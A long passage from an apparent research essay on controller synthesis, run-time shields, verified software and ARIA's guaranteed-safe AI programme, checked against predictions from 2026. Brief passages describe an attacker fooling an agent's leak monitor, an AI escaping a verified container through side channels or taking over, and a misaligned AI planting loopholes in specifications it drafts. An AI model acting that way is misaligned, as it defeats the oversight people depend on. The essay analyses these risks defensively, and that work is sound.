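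A run-time check can also come too late, as when a meter records the three-unit shortfall only once the battery is empty. The check is useful only if it leaves enough time for a person or a backup controller to act. *Planning and Synthesis Under Assumptions* (2018) makes the related point that an agent that makes its own assumptions false loses its model of the world, and may not have reached its goal either.

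### When an optimizer finds the model's mistakes

The average accuracy of a world model is a poor guide to its accuracy on the actions that an AI system will choose. Suppose a planner for a warehouse robot compares a million routes. The world model wrongly classifies 100 dangerous routes as safe and classifies the rest correctly, so it is 99.99% accurate on routes chosen at random. But the planner picks the fastest route that the model classifies as safe. If the 100 misclassified routes are shortcuts through areas where forklifts drive, they may be faster than any safe route, in which case the planner will choose a dangerous route every time.

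A thorough search for the best result tends to find errors that make a result look better than it is. The planner can do this without any information that the model is wrong, just as slugs found a controller that violated an assumption without any information about the assumption's purpose. A more capable optimizer makes this worse because it considers more options, including ones nobody thought of when testing the model. A weaker planner that compared only ten routes probably wouldn't encounter any of the 100 errors.

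This also affects the formula from Dalrymple and colleagues, which assumes that the model is wrong with probability at most ε in each step. That limit has to hold for the steps the AI system takes. An estimate of ε from past operation reflects the actions of earlier controllers and may be far too low for a new one.

Uncertainty sets can solve the problem if they are wide enough for every available action. If the model treats the traffic in an aisle as unknown, the system can't prove that a shortcut through that aisle is safe, however long it searches. But the system also can't use new solutions where data are scarce, even if many of them are safe, and finding new solutions is one of the main reasons to use a capable AI system.

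Engineers could instead test the model on the plans that the optimizer proposes, correct any errors they find, and run the optimizer again, which concentrates testing where it is most needed. In the warehouse, they might have to repeat this 100 times before the planner proposed a safe route, and each test would mean trying a dangerous route in reality. That is feasible with an empty robot and a supervisor who can stop the forklifts, but much less so for medical advice or a national power grid.

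A model that has learned only which events occur together is especially vulnerable. Medical records might show that people who take fewer drugs are healthier, mainly because healthy people need fewer drugs. A model trained on these records could predict new ones very accurately, but a chatbot that used it to choose the advice with the best predicted outcome might tell sick people to stop taking their medication.

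## Where has synthesis been used, and what did those cases share?

A wrong world model does harm only once somebody relies on it, and few synthesized controllers have got that far. Model checking spread much further. Kupferman (2012), in *Recent challenges and ideas in temporal synthesis*, observed that model checking had led to verification tools that industry uses, while synthesis was entering industry slowly. Kupferman gave four kinds of reasons:

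- theoretical: the worst-case complexity is very high;
- algorithmic: the classical procedure has to determinize automata and solve parity games;
- methodological: researchers had no satisfactory way to synthesize a large system part by part;
- practical: the controllers may meet the specification in a peculiar way, and may be larger or less well structured than an engineer's.

Better tools have since eased the algorithmic problems, and reasoning models can often write a short controller where older tools produced a huge circuit. But these tools and models help only an engineer who already has a specification.

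In his 2018 lecture on the "siren song" of synthesis, Vardi described a common complaint that model checking comes only after a team has spent heavily on a design and, since every design contains errors, becomes part of the debugging. Synthesis was supposed to avoid this waste. But having an existing design to check also makes model checking easier to adopt. A model checker may find a serious bug in an existing arbiter from a single rule, such as the ban on double grants. Given only that rule, a synthesis tool could return an arbiter that never grants anything, so synthesis becomes useful only when the specification is nearly complete.

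Engineers who control machinery faced more mundane obstacles to using synthesis. According to *Modeling for supervisor synthesis*, they were unfamiliar with automata and had no clear guidelines for building the models. *Synthesized fault-tolerant supervisory controllers, with an application to a rotating bridge* (2021) adds that until recently the algorithms could not handle problems of industrial size. Both papers are about supervisory control, which is related to reactive synthesis and has produced some of the best-documented uses of automatic controller synthesis.

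### Dutch bridges and locks

Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham introduced supervisory control in 1987. An engineer describes the machinery, or "plant", as a set of small automata, one for each motor, light or sensor, and adds requirements. An algorithm then computes a supervisor, which blocks commands that could lead to a violation and allows all others. The supervisor can't block sensor readings, so if a reading could cause a violation, it has to block the commands that lead up to that reading.

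*Supervisor Synthesis* (Fokkink, Goorden and colleagues) illustrates this with the gate of a waterway lock. The gate's motor is on or off, and a sensor reports whether the water is level on both sides. The motor may start only when the water is level, so the supervisor blocks the start command in one of the four possible states. A slightly different requirement, that the motor must never be on while the water is uneven, would make the gate useless. The supervisor can't prevent the reading from changing while the motor is on, so it would have to stop the motor from ever starting.

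A supervisor must also keep it possible to return to a normal state, such as a lowered bridge with open barriers and green traffic lights. LTL's liveness rules are stronger because they require that something actually happens. The weaker guarantee is often enough for a bridge, because a human operator decides when to open and close it.

Many of the published cases come from Rijkswaterstaat, the Dutch agency that runs the country's main roads and waterways. It had good reason to look for better methods, because the replacement control systems it installed in 2016 for the bridges and locks on the Afsluitdijk, a long dam in the north, proved unreliable. Fokkink's *Formal Stuff can be Surprisingly Useful* reproduces a 2019 news report that a lasting repair would take up to two years. Nobody had been hurt, which a regional broadcaster credited to alert operators.

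*The Road Ahead for Supervisor Synthesis*, by Goorden, Moormann and colleagues, describes a fairly small waterway lock at Tilburg. Its gates, lights, sensors and 25 operator buttons can combine in 6 × 10³² ways. Systems engineers wrote 142 requirements, and a single supervisor for the whole lock had about 6 × 10²⁴ states. The researchers split the requirements and components into simpler ones and synthesized a separate supervisor for each group of related parts. Together, these supervisors needed only 770 million states. Kupferman said temporal synthesis lacked this kind of part-by-part method, though it needs an extra check because separate supervisors can together bring the lock to a standstill. Reijnen, Goorden and colleagues tested code for this lock on an experimental set-up in *Supervisory Control Synthesis for a Waterway Lock*.

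The grouping also exposed a mistake in the requirements, where the engineers had copied some text and left "stop4" instead of changing it to "stop3". As a result, one of the lock's stop buttons appeared in far fewer requirements than the others, even though they do much the same thing. Synthesis alone would not have caught this, since a supervisor can satisfy the mistyped requirements.

Researchers took synthesis further on a rotating bridge in the same town, which has 39 actuators, 51 sensors and 26 operator commands. Its 22 safety requirements already existed in plain language, and most are as simple as "the motor will only start when the barriers are closed". The researchers turned them into 48 formal conditions and added 118 more for ordinary operation. For one night, Rijkswaterstaat closed the bridge to traffic and ran it on the generated code. The professional operators noticed no difference,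 and the code passed the existing acceptance tests. Fokkink and colleagues call this "real-life operation", which overstates a one-night test without traffic.

Reuse worked better for bridges than for tunnels. The researchers used a library of standard modules to develop supervisors for a family of 17 bridges. According to the thesis *Supervisory control synthesis for tunnels*, each tunnel needs a new controller because local circumstances and contractors' choices make tunnels differ despite a national standard. A supervisor for a two-level tunnel in Maastricht was so large that researchers could validate it only after exploiting the symmetry between its parts.

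Roos reported in March 2025 that Rijkswaterstaat was adopting synthesis for renovations of movable bridges and locks (*Rijkswaterstaat, TNO-ESI and TUE improve control requirements in tenders*). The pilots had included bridges and a lock on the Afsluitdijk. The agency uses synthesis to work out and correct the requirements before it invites bids. Contractors still write the control software, and the agency is only exploring code generation, according to *Successful collaboration with RWS* by TNO-ESI, one of the research partners. Fokkink's slides say that the agency generates software this way, but the TNO-ESI account is more specific. Correcting requirements before bidding is close to the second use that Pnueli proposed in 2006, which was to check a specification before anybody starts building.

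The agency still gains a lot from this. Its programme manager expects to need less coordination with contractors after the tender, and simulations can show operators early in the design how a bridge will work.

Supervisory control has also been used in other industries, including in research projects with the chip-machine maker ASML and the medical-equipment maker Philips. *Overview and Performance Evaluation of Supervisory Controller Synthesis with Eclipse ESCET v4.0* (Hendriks, Reniers and colleagues, 2025) states that complex models still need faster algorithms, and that methods for richer requirements, such as temporal-logic formulas, have not yet handled cases of industrial size. The AMBA bus arbiter is nearly a counterexample, since its specification came from a commercial standard, but the reported results stopped at twelve of the sixteen masters.

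### Robots and self-driving cars

Robotics researchers use temporal logic to specify missions such as "keep visiting every room, and return to the dock when the battery is low". The designer divides the building into regions. The synthesized controller picks the next region, and conventional software drives the robot there. Ten rooms, ten doors that are open or shut, and a battery that is full or low give 10 × 2¹⁰ × 2 = 20,480 positions, few enough for a GR(1) tool to handle easily.

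The game is this small because the designer left out almost everything about the robot's movement. The proof therefore assumes that the robot can cross from one region to the next whenever the map allows it. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues point out in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) that a simplified model of a physical environment has to be faithful and precise enough, which is hard to achieve in practice and requires more computation.

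Self-driving cars can use the same division of labour. Piskac (2023), in *Program Synthesis*, describes a traffic planner that decides whether to stay in the lane, overtake, stop or reverse. A program above it chooses the route, and one below it works out the exact path. The planner's specification combines traffic rules, such as avoiding collisions, with goals such as eventually reaching a checkpoint.

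Piskac, who helped develop Temporal Stream Logic, reports that synthesizing the project's driving controller took under four seconds. The controller ran in a simulator, while the project's music player was released in Google's app store. Researchers wrote the specifications for both. In 2023, Piskac described applications of reactive synthesis as "still limited to small examples".

### Shields for learned policies

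Alshiekh and colleagues proposed synthesizing only a safety component, called a shield, and using a learning algorithm to find a policy that performs well. The shield intervenes only when the policy's next action could make a safety violation unavoidable. It can give the policy a list of safe actions to choose from, or check the chosen action and replace it if necessary.

Their example is a car heading for a cliff. Suppose that in each step the car can change its speed by at most one, and then moves that many squares. It is travelling at speed three with nine squares left. If it accelerates to four, it will need at least 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 squares to stop, so it will go over the edge in the fourth step. The shield therefore blocks the acceleration while the edge is still nine squares away. Staying at speed three is safe, because the car can then stop within 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 squares.

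To build the shield, the designer supplies a safety rule and a simplified model of how the car moves. The algorithm combines them into a game and solves it in the same way as the small arbiter game, starting by removing every position beyond the edge. An action is safe if it leads to one of the remaining positions whatever the environment does. The rule for when the battery controller may switch off the gas plant is also a shield, and a neural network could save gas by choosing among the actions the rule allows.

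Computing the shield requires the safety rule and the simplified model but no information about the network, so shielding is possible for policies that are far too large to verify. The model can leave out the car's destination, its fuel consumption and the passengers' comfort.

Dalrymple's design for power grids uses a similar test, but with a fixed backup controller. If the car's backup only brakes, this test gives the same rule as the shield. If the car could also steer around the cliff, the shield would allow higher speeds, because its algorithm accounts for every possible escape, while the backup uses only one. However, the backup's designers need to verify only that one escape.

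Both methods depend on the model. If the model allows the brakes to fail every time, no moving car counts as safe. Designers therefore want shields that limit the probability of an accident, but these turned out to be more complicated.

A simple probabilistic shield limits the risk of each action. With a 1% limit, a car that takes 100 actions at that limit has a 63% chance of an accident. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that a shield can't in general keep the total risk below a limit without changing some policies that are already sufficiently safe.

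Suppose a warehouse robot is equally likely to be sent to aisle A or aisle B. Each aisle has a shortcut that always ends in a collision, and the owner accepts a 50% risk of collision. A policy that takes the shortcut only in aisle A meets this limit, and so does one that takes it only in aisle B. A shield that interferes with neither policy must allow the shortcut in both aisles, so it also allows a policy that takes the shortcut in whichever aisle the robot is sent to and collides every time.

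The shield observes only one aisle in each run, so it needs an assumption about the other. A pessimistic shield uses the worst case and blocks both shortcuts, while an optimistic shield uses the best case and allows both. Heck and colleagues also build shields that commit in advance, for example to allowing the shortcut only in aisle A. These keep the total risk below the limit and gradually allow more as they process records of past decisions.

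In the experiments, the pessimistic shields allowed no more actions than classical shields, while the optimistic ones blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions. The shields that grew from records stayed safe and allowed significantly more actions than the alternatives. Their main drawback is that they may need very large sets of records. Their guarantee also assumes that the model's probabilities are correct. Other researchers want to learn the model from data, as in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), so their safety argument depends partly on the quality of the data.

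### Limiting the risk of a leak by an AI agent

AI agents that work with files and email have a similar problem with probabilities. Palumbo and colleagues enforced rules that need yes-or-no answers to questions such as whether a file is sensitive, but the software that answers these questions makes mistakes. In *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026) calculate an upper bound on the probability that an action breaks a rule, and block the action if the bound is too high.

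In one example, an agent removes sensitive data from file A, merges the result with file B and emails it to an outside company. File A is sensitive with probability 90% and file B with probability 20%, and the redaction tool fails 10% of the time. If these events were independent, the chance of a leak would be 27.2%. But the tool may fail on the kind of data that file A contains, and file B may be sensitive only when the redaction works. The chance of a leak could then be as high as 10% + 20% = 30%. If the company running the agent blocks anything with a risk of 30% or more, it would block the email only under the second calculation.

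The difference can be much larger. If the agent runs a tool with a 10% failure rate twice on one file, a calculation that assumes independence puts the chance of two failures at 1%. If the tool always misses the same data, the actual chance is 10%.

The exact worst case takes exponential time to compute, so the researchers use an upper bound that takes polynomial time. The monitor may therefore block a safe action, but it won't underestimate the risk implied by its probabilities. On standard agent benchmarks, they report a better balance between security and usefulness than earlier methods achieved.

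Nothing here requires a game, because a file doesn't leak until the agent sends it, so the monitor can wait for that action and block it. The car, in contrast, has to brake long before the cliff. The hard part is getting the probabilities right. An engineer measures how often each tool fails on test data, and the method then assumes that attackers can't make failures more likely. That assumption can fail if an attacker learns to write text that the detector misses. Solko-Breslin and colleagues suggest using such tools only on trusted inputs or making them robust, but leave it to others to find out whether this works.

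### Systems that people verified by hand

Some of the strongest evidence for formal guarantees in real use comes from systems that people programmed and then proved correct. seL4 is an operating-system kernel, the program that controls what all other programs can access. In 2009 a team led by Gerwin Klein proved that its 8,700 lines of C code do what a formal specification requires. The proof took about 20 person-years, compared with about two for designing and writing the kernel. The specification was about 4,900 lines, more than half the length of the code. The original proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware and a few hundred lines of assembly code were correct.

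DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, used the seL4 kernel in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), which began in 2012. One of the test vehicles was Boeing's Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot. The engineers verified only part of its software and used the kernel to separate the flight controls from less trusted programs, such as the one that ran the camera. In a test, hackers who started with control of the camera's software had six weeks to reach the flight controls and failed.

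Like a shield, the kernel enforces a narrow rule around software that nobody has proved correct. But its rule is about which programs can reach which parts of the computer, and engineers can state it exactly without modeling the weather or the battlefield. The test covered hacking, so it provides little evidence that the helicopter would avoid flying into a hill.

AI agents could presumably write such a proof much faster today, but people who know what a kernel should do would still have to check the specification.

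### What the cases have in common

| Case | Size | Who wrote the requirements | How far it got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock at Tilburg | 6 × 10³² combinations | Systems engineers | Experimental set-up |
| Rotating bridge | 39 actuators, 51 sensors | Existing safety rules, which researchers formalized | One night on the real bridge |
| Driving controller | More than 20 sensors | Researchers | Simulator |
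| Music player | One phone app | Researchers | Public app store |
| AMBA arbiter | Up to 12 masters | Researchers, from ARM's standard | Worked with hand-written bus components |
| seL4 | 8,700 lines of C | The verification team | Real use, including a test helicopter |

The number of states explains little about which projects succeeded. The lock has far more states than the robot in ten rooms, but its components are simple, and most requirements connect only a few of them. Engineers also built the lock, so they know what each motor can do and which signals the controller can block. They can also add faults, such as a broken sensor, to the model. For a bridge over the river IJssel, researchers synthesized a supervisor that keeps working when one of a pair of stop signs fails.

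The requirements mostly forbid particular actions in situations a sensor can recognize, and many existed before anyone tried synthesis. Rijkswaterstaat had already developed a strict way of structuring and wording requirements to make its contractors' designs more uniform, which also helped with reuse. The 17 bridges could share modules because a barrier does much the same thing on each, whereas Termite's users had to write several hundred lines for every new device.

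In each case, somebody could also judge whether the result was good. Professional operators know how a bridge should behave, ARM's helpdesk found errors in the arbiter's specification, and a user can hear whether the music has stopped. These people caught problems that a proof could not reveal, because they compared the controller with what they wanted rather than with the formula.

Not every case fits this pattern. The music player has no model of the phone or its audio software, but its guarantee is only about when the app starts and stops the music. seL4's specification is broad, since it describes everything the kernel does, but a specialist team spent years on it and designed the kernel to be verifiable. The monitor for AI agents fits least well, because nobody has a finite model of all the documents and people an agent may encounter. Solko-Breslin and colleagues model only how sensitive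 data moves from one file to another, and represent everything else with a few failure rates.

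## What does this record predict for guaranteed-safe AI, and what has happened since 2024?

Synthesis and verification worked where people knew the machinery, already had most of the requirements and could tell a good controller from a bad one. If guaranteed-safe AI follows the same path, four things should happen:

1. Finding proofs and policies becomes cheap before writing specifications does.
2. The first successes come in narrow domains where one model serves many systems.
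3. Failures come from wrong assumptions and specifications, and rarely from wrong proofs.
4. Researchers turn from generating whole systems to checking parts of them and enforcing rules at run time.

These predictions were written in December 2026, when some of the outcomes were already known, so a match with events is weaker evidence than it would have been had they been written in 2024.

### Proofs before specifications

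Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) contains the strongest evidence for the first prediction. In a project with the company Theorem, Anthropic's AI model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. These libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program unusual inputs and report any crash. A fuzz test can try only a tiny sample of the possible inputs. An eight-byte input has 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible values, and trying them all at a million per second would take more than half a million years.

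The project turned such tests into theorems. Each theorem states that the compiled program exits normally on every input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. The theorems cover 239 tests, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The Russian technology site OpenNET (2026) reports that the proofs total about 180 million lines, with roughly 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed, and prepared fixes.

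The specifications took almost no effort to write, because programmers had already written the fuzz tests, and "it must not crash" is a reasonable requirement for nearly any program. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with logic bugs, which this requirement misses. A logic bug is a conflict between what a program does and the implicit rules for how it should work, and it rarely causes a failure that an automated tool can detect. For example, a web shop could accept the same voucher twice without ever crashing, so a theorem that it never crashes would be true despite the bug. To rule out the bug, somebody first has to write down the rule about vouchers.

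A year earlier, *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) had forecast that verification would become cheap because a proof checker catches any mistake a language model makes in a proof. No comparable program detects mistakes in the specification.

Formal verification has already become much faster and less expensive for people who know what to prove. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes how one person, using many AI agents and consumer subscriptions, built and verified a whole stack, from an application down to a chip design ready for manufacturing, in five weeks. The author is a specialist in formal methods and does not claim that other researchers could repeat this.

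One reply is that AI can write specifications too, and some of the 2026 results support it. According to OpenNET, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format conforms to the published standard. The standard is written in English, so the project needed a formal version of it. Antithesis' *Verifying formal models of Raft implementations* (2026) describes using AI to write formal models of two widely used libraries for Raft, a protocol that keeps several computers in agreement. The researchers checked the models against the software using trace validation, which compares recorded runs of the software with the runs that the model allows.

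In both projects, the AI's formal text had to agree with an existing standard or running program. Most tasks in the physical world have neither. A team that ARIA funded to improve pharmaceutical supply chains interviewed more than 80 people in the industry as part of its modelling work, according to ARIA's programme page. So far, AI has mostly made specifications easier to write where somebody had already written them down in another form.

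### Narrow domains and reusable models

Verified software in 2026 is more like the Dutch bridges, which share modules, than like Termite's device drivers. The no-crash theorems all rely on the same model of RISC-V processors and the Linux operating system, so each new program needs only its own theorem and proof.

*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a similar project for x86, the processor type in most PCs and servers. Its first result is a proof that covers a Linux program from start to finish. x86 instructions are harder to model than those of RISC-V, but the model is useful for far more programs. It also works for programs from many compilers and programming languages, because they all become x86 machine code. Since the proof is about that machine code, it doesn't depend on the compiler being free of bugs.

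Other projects have chosen small, critical targets. According to Parno's *Developing provably correct Rust code with Verus* (2026), Amazon has proved the correctness of key components of its Nitro Isolation Engine, which keeps the virtual machines of different cloud customers apart. Galois' *High Voltage* describes an attempt to use AI to verify about 1,200 lines of the Linux kernel. This code contains the handshake that two computers use to agree on keys in WireGuard, a program for encrypted connections.

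This prediction was fairly likely to come true, since almost any technology works first on easier cases. The part about reuse is more informative. A processor's manufacturer publishes what each instruction does, and every chip of that type is supposed to do the same, so people can write the model once and check it against a reference. Nothing comparable exists for patients, weather or financial markets, so the success of verified software is little evidence of how soon similar guarantees will be possible there.

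Nora Ammann, who now directs ARIA's programme, has argued in reply to critics that narrow applications can add up, because the same workflow could produce many guarantees even if each might cover only one power grid or supply chain. Ammann also accepts part of the prediction, saying that guaranteed-safe AI suits domains that are scientifically well understood and not chaotic, and that it is not a promising way to build safe chatbots.

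### Where failures occur

Most of the bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found in verified distributed systems fit this prediction, but a few were in the verification tools. The bug that made Lean accept a false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is another exception. Such bugs are serious, but patching the tool fixes them for every user, whereas a wrong assumption about a particular hospital has to be found at that hospital.

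In *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety*, Dougherty (2025) distinguishes a gap between specification and implementation, where the computer didn't do what it should have, from a gap between the world and the specification, where "your 'shoulds'" were wrong. A proof closes only the first gap. Attackers can still use side channels, which are physical effects that the model leaves out, for instance by working out a secret key from how long a chip takes to process it.

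The no-crash theorems have limits that are easy to recognize. They don't cover a 65-megabyte file. They also don't cover a version of the same library compiled for a laptop, because its machine code differs from the RISC-V code in the proof. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) treats such limits as the conditions that give a proof its meaning, which is fair as long as users know them.

Engineers used a verification tool on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Dickson (2024) points out in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that the tool covered errors in the program, but not the physics of the landing or a defective transistor. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk. Flawless software would therefore lower the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

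Supporters can reasonably see this pattern as a success. If proofs remove most errors from the implementation, the remaining ones will be elsewhere, and there is usually less to inspect in a specification than in a whole system. In a new thesis for ARIA, Ammann writes that trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". ARIA therefore wants tools that show people edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions.

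All this evidence comes from ordinary software and spacecraft. A proper test of the prediction would need guaranteed-safe AI systems that had been in service for years, and a list of what went wrong with them.

### Checking parts and enforcing rules

Termite's developers gave up fully automatic generation, and Dougherty has similarly lowered expectations, writing, "I am not trying to prove the AI correct, whatever that means."

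One reason is that proofs about neural networks take so much computation. In 2024, Gross and colleagues tried to find compact proofs about small transformers, the type of network behind language models. Even for a toy problem, the computation required grew almost with the cube of the network's width, so a network ten times as wide would need nearly a thousand times as much. Dougherty regards this as close to a negative result and considers proofs about the network itself a "nonstarter".

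Dougherty would instead verify the infrastructure around an AI, including the encrypted connections that people use to control remote computers. The AI could also run inside a verified container and affect the world only by submitting small programs with proofs that they meet a specification. A superhuman AI might still escape through a side channel, but Dougherty expects AI to become extremely good at writing proofs before it becomes superhuman, which would give people time to use the container. Dougherty has also renamed a newsletter that used to be about guaranteed-safe AI. It is now called *Can we secure AI with formal methods?* (2025), and a funder has paid for work on its new subject.

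Interest in run-time rules is growing too. On The Cognitive Revolution's *The Great Security Update*, Kathleen Fisher, who led DARPA's HACMS programme and now heads ARIA, and Byron Cook of Amazon discussed policy checks and guardrails for agents alongside verified infrastructure. But Alur, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025) write in *Science of Safe AI*, a report on a workshop funded by the US National Science Foundation, that a monitor often lacks the ground truth while the system is running. It can check which drug an agent orders, for example, but not whether the diagnosis was right.

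One objection to this prediction is that proponents never planned to verify a large AI model. Ammann makes this point, and the record supports it. Dalrymple's designs already had a monitor and a backup controller, and the framework lets developers obtain a policy by any method. Run-time enforcement is therefore consistent with the original idea, but the intended scope has changed. In 2024, ARIA wanted a general workflow in which a powerful AI would produce complete solutions with proofs for many industries, whereas in 2026 it is paying for individual components.

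There are still few tests of the broader idea. Shallow Review's *Guaranteed-Safe AI* lists SafePlanBench, by Agustín Martinez Suñé and Tan Zhi Xuan, which evaluates a guaranteed-safe approach for agents built on language models. It also lists a benchmark for "vericoding", in which an AI must write a program and prove that it meets a formal specification. That benchmark supplies the specification, so it measures progress on the step that should become easy according to the first prediction.

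### ARIA's programme as a test

Safeguarded AI is the closest thing to a test of these predictions, because ARIA announced a plan, committed £59 million to it and has publicly explained its changes to the plan. The programme began in mid-2024 and will end in late 2027.

| Part | Original plan | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tooling | A language and software for world models, specifications and proofs, aimed at physical control systems | Larger budget, and a wider scope that includes software and hardware |
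| Machine learning | £18 million for a non-profit organization to develop the AI for the workflow | Cancelled |
| Applications | Uses of the gatekeeper in areas such as energy, clinical trials and telecommunications | Cybersecurity first, with no second round for physical systems |

The machine-learning award ended first. ARIA had planned to pay up to five teams for three and a half months to write full proposals. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview from 28 November, Dalrymple said that every frontier model of the preceding year had been more capable than expected. Dalrymple thought a dedicated team would now add less, because many of the abilities that the workflow needed would probably arrive "by default", and that ARIA would most likely choose none of the applicants. ARIA ended the award after a colleague asked why they didn't simply stop.

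ARIA moved the £18 million to tooling. Dalrymple's preferred first demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect internet connections between parts of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. Many of these connections once ran over dedicated wires.

ARIA then dropped its second call for applications in physical systems, although existing projects could run to their planned end. It had wanted to show that people could use powerful AI through a gatekeeper at much lower risk than through a general chat interface. This made most sense if developers kept the most dangerous models off the open market, and ARIA said fast progress had refuted the hypothesis that they might. Dalrymple became the programme's technical adviser, and Ammann took over as director.

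In a May 2026 thesis, Ammann gives two reasons for the new direction: AI progress was faster than expected, and timely international agreement on a gatekeeper workflow had become less likely. The programme therefore aims to make society more resilient, starting with secure software. In its current funding call, ARIA invites teams to build security-critical components with machine-checked proofs, "under clearly stated threat models and assumptions". The teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team attacks each finished system.

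Cancelling the machine-learning award fits the first prediction well. ARIA expected that the ability to find policies and proofs would become available without its funding, so it spent the money on other tools, including some that help people write and audit specifications. The fit is imperfect because the same budget also funds faster storage and checking of proofs.

The move to cybersecurity fits the second and fourth predictions, but ARIA did not give the reasons that the history of synthesis would suggest. It did not say that specifications for power grids or clinical trials were too hard to write. Dalrymple mentioned shorter timelines and the faster feedback that software offers, which might have led ARIA to choose software even if specifications for power grids were easy to write. The lack of international agreement has no counterpart in synthesis, because using a synthesized circuit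 such as a bus arbiter does not require such an agreement.

Difficulty with specifications may have contributed, but none of ARIA's stated reasons support that. ARIA also gave up its best chance to find out when it dropped the second round. The new thesis still lists energy, medical devices and epidemiology as later uses, and Ammann leaves open whether to hold another call for applications in 2027.

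Work on the underlying mathematics continues. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists some of the theory projects as closed and others as ongoing, including one on certifying AI agents and one on certificates for temporal logic. The work is meant to produce a dissertation-length definition of languages for world models, specifications and proofs. Even if it succeeds, someone will still have to use those languages to describe real settings, such as a hospital.

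### The critics and their replies

Dickson made several of these predictions in 2024, before the results were in. The essay accepts that AI would help with proving theorems and argues that the greatest difficulties come earlier, in modelling and specification. It describes five limitations:

- proofs apply to symbols, not to the physical world;
- most of the worst AI threats are too complex to model;
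- nobody can measure the starting conditions precisely enough;
- AI won't help enough until it is superintelligent;
- users can't easily confirm that a proof belongs to the system in front of them.

The main example is a machine that provably never makes harmful DNA. Dickson argues that precisely predicting the effect of a new virus would require a physical simulation of a human body over several years. In 2022, researchers simulated one very simple cell for 20 minutes of its life, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

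Ammann replies that a safety proof needs a model that errs on the side of caution, not a precise prediction. For example, a virus can't infect anybody if none of its proteins can help it enter a human cell. A checker could compare each viral protein with each protein on the surface of human cells, and would have to model only a tiny patch of cell membrane. Ammann admits that such a check is still too hard and would also reject some useful gene therapies.

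This is a good answer to the demand for whole-body simulations. But it replaces "harmful" with "able to enter a human cell", which misses a case Dickson had already mentioned, DNA inserted directly with a gene-editing tool. One reader of the essay preferred a narrower goal, a synthesizer that provably can't make certain known pathogens. That rule is much easier to write down, but it doesn't cover unknown viruses. Each of the three versions trades coverage against feasibility, as a choice of environment assumptions does in reactive synthesis.

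Steve Omohundro answered Dickson differently in the discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, arguing that engineers don't have to verify arbitrary systems because they can design new ones to be verifiable. seL4 supports this argument. He also reported that several experts expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human with a PhD by 2026, and the long Lean proofs of that year support their prediction.

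Another participant accepted all this for proofs that a program resists attack, but saw no way to prove that a program is harmless to everyone else. Suppose a program sends a series of ordinary requests that trigger an unknown bug in a stranger's database. To rule this out, the specification would have to describe every way other systems can fail. Better provers don't help, because the difficulty is in stating the theorem. Omohundro replied to a related question that the aim is the narrower one of protecting infrastructure against AI attacks. Another objection was that a hostile AI could build its own infrastructure, and Omohundro agreed that this problem is potentially huge.

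Events have partly contradicted Dickson's fourth limitation. In 2026, AI gave verification major support without being superintelligent, at least for software, and cyberattacks are a significant threat. This doesn't affect Dickson's examples from biology and disinformation. For the fifth limitation, Ammann suggests using cryptographic methods and tamper-resistant hardware to tie a proof to a system. The new ARIA thesis lists this problem as needing further research, so both sides agree that it is unsolved.

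Zac Hatfield-Dodds is harsher. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds welcomes AI that develops verified tools, but denies that this can replace work on AI safety. Responding to Ammann, Hatfield-Dodds complained that advocates describe closed, well-understood domains when asked whether the approach is feasible, and the dangers of powerful AI when asked why it matters. Different advocates often make the two arguments, so no single person need be inconsistent, but there is a real gap between the arguments. A verified firewall would be useful, but we still wouldn't know how to get safe medical advice from a powerful AI.

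Dougherty responds by promising less, treating formal methods as one of several imperfect layers of defence. A hardened power grid would make a takeover by an escaped AI slower and harder, even if nobody can prove anything about the AI.

Surveys of specialists are consistent with this more modest role. In *Expert Survey* (2025), 53 specialists rated research on AI reliability and security. Forecasting of AI capabilities ranked first, and six of the ten most promising approaches were about better evaluations of dangerous capabilities. The survey multiplied importance by tractability, each rated out of five, so an approach rated vital but nearly hopeless scores 5 × 1 = 5, while one rated average on both scores 3 × 3 = 9. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) ranks formal verification of security properties ninth in importance and expects AI coding agents to make it practical on a larger scale. Its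 subject is again security, which is easier to specify than harm.

### How far does the analogy hold?

Synthesis researchers wrote their specifications by hand for most of the field's history. Developers of guaranteed-safe AI can ask a model to draft a specification, check it for odd consequences and propose test cases. If these tools improve as quickly as provers did, the first prediction could be true for only a few years.

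A misaligned AI that drafts a specification could leave a loophole on purpose, which a synthesis algorithm would not do. For this reason, Ammann doesn't want AI to take over world modelling completely, and would have people audit the models. The new thesis also acknowledges that the benefit of AI depends on how aligned and reliable it is. If people have to check every line for deliberate loopholes, AI speeds up the drafting but not the reviewing.

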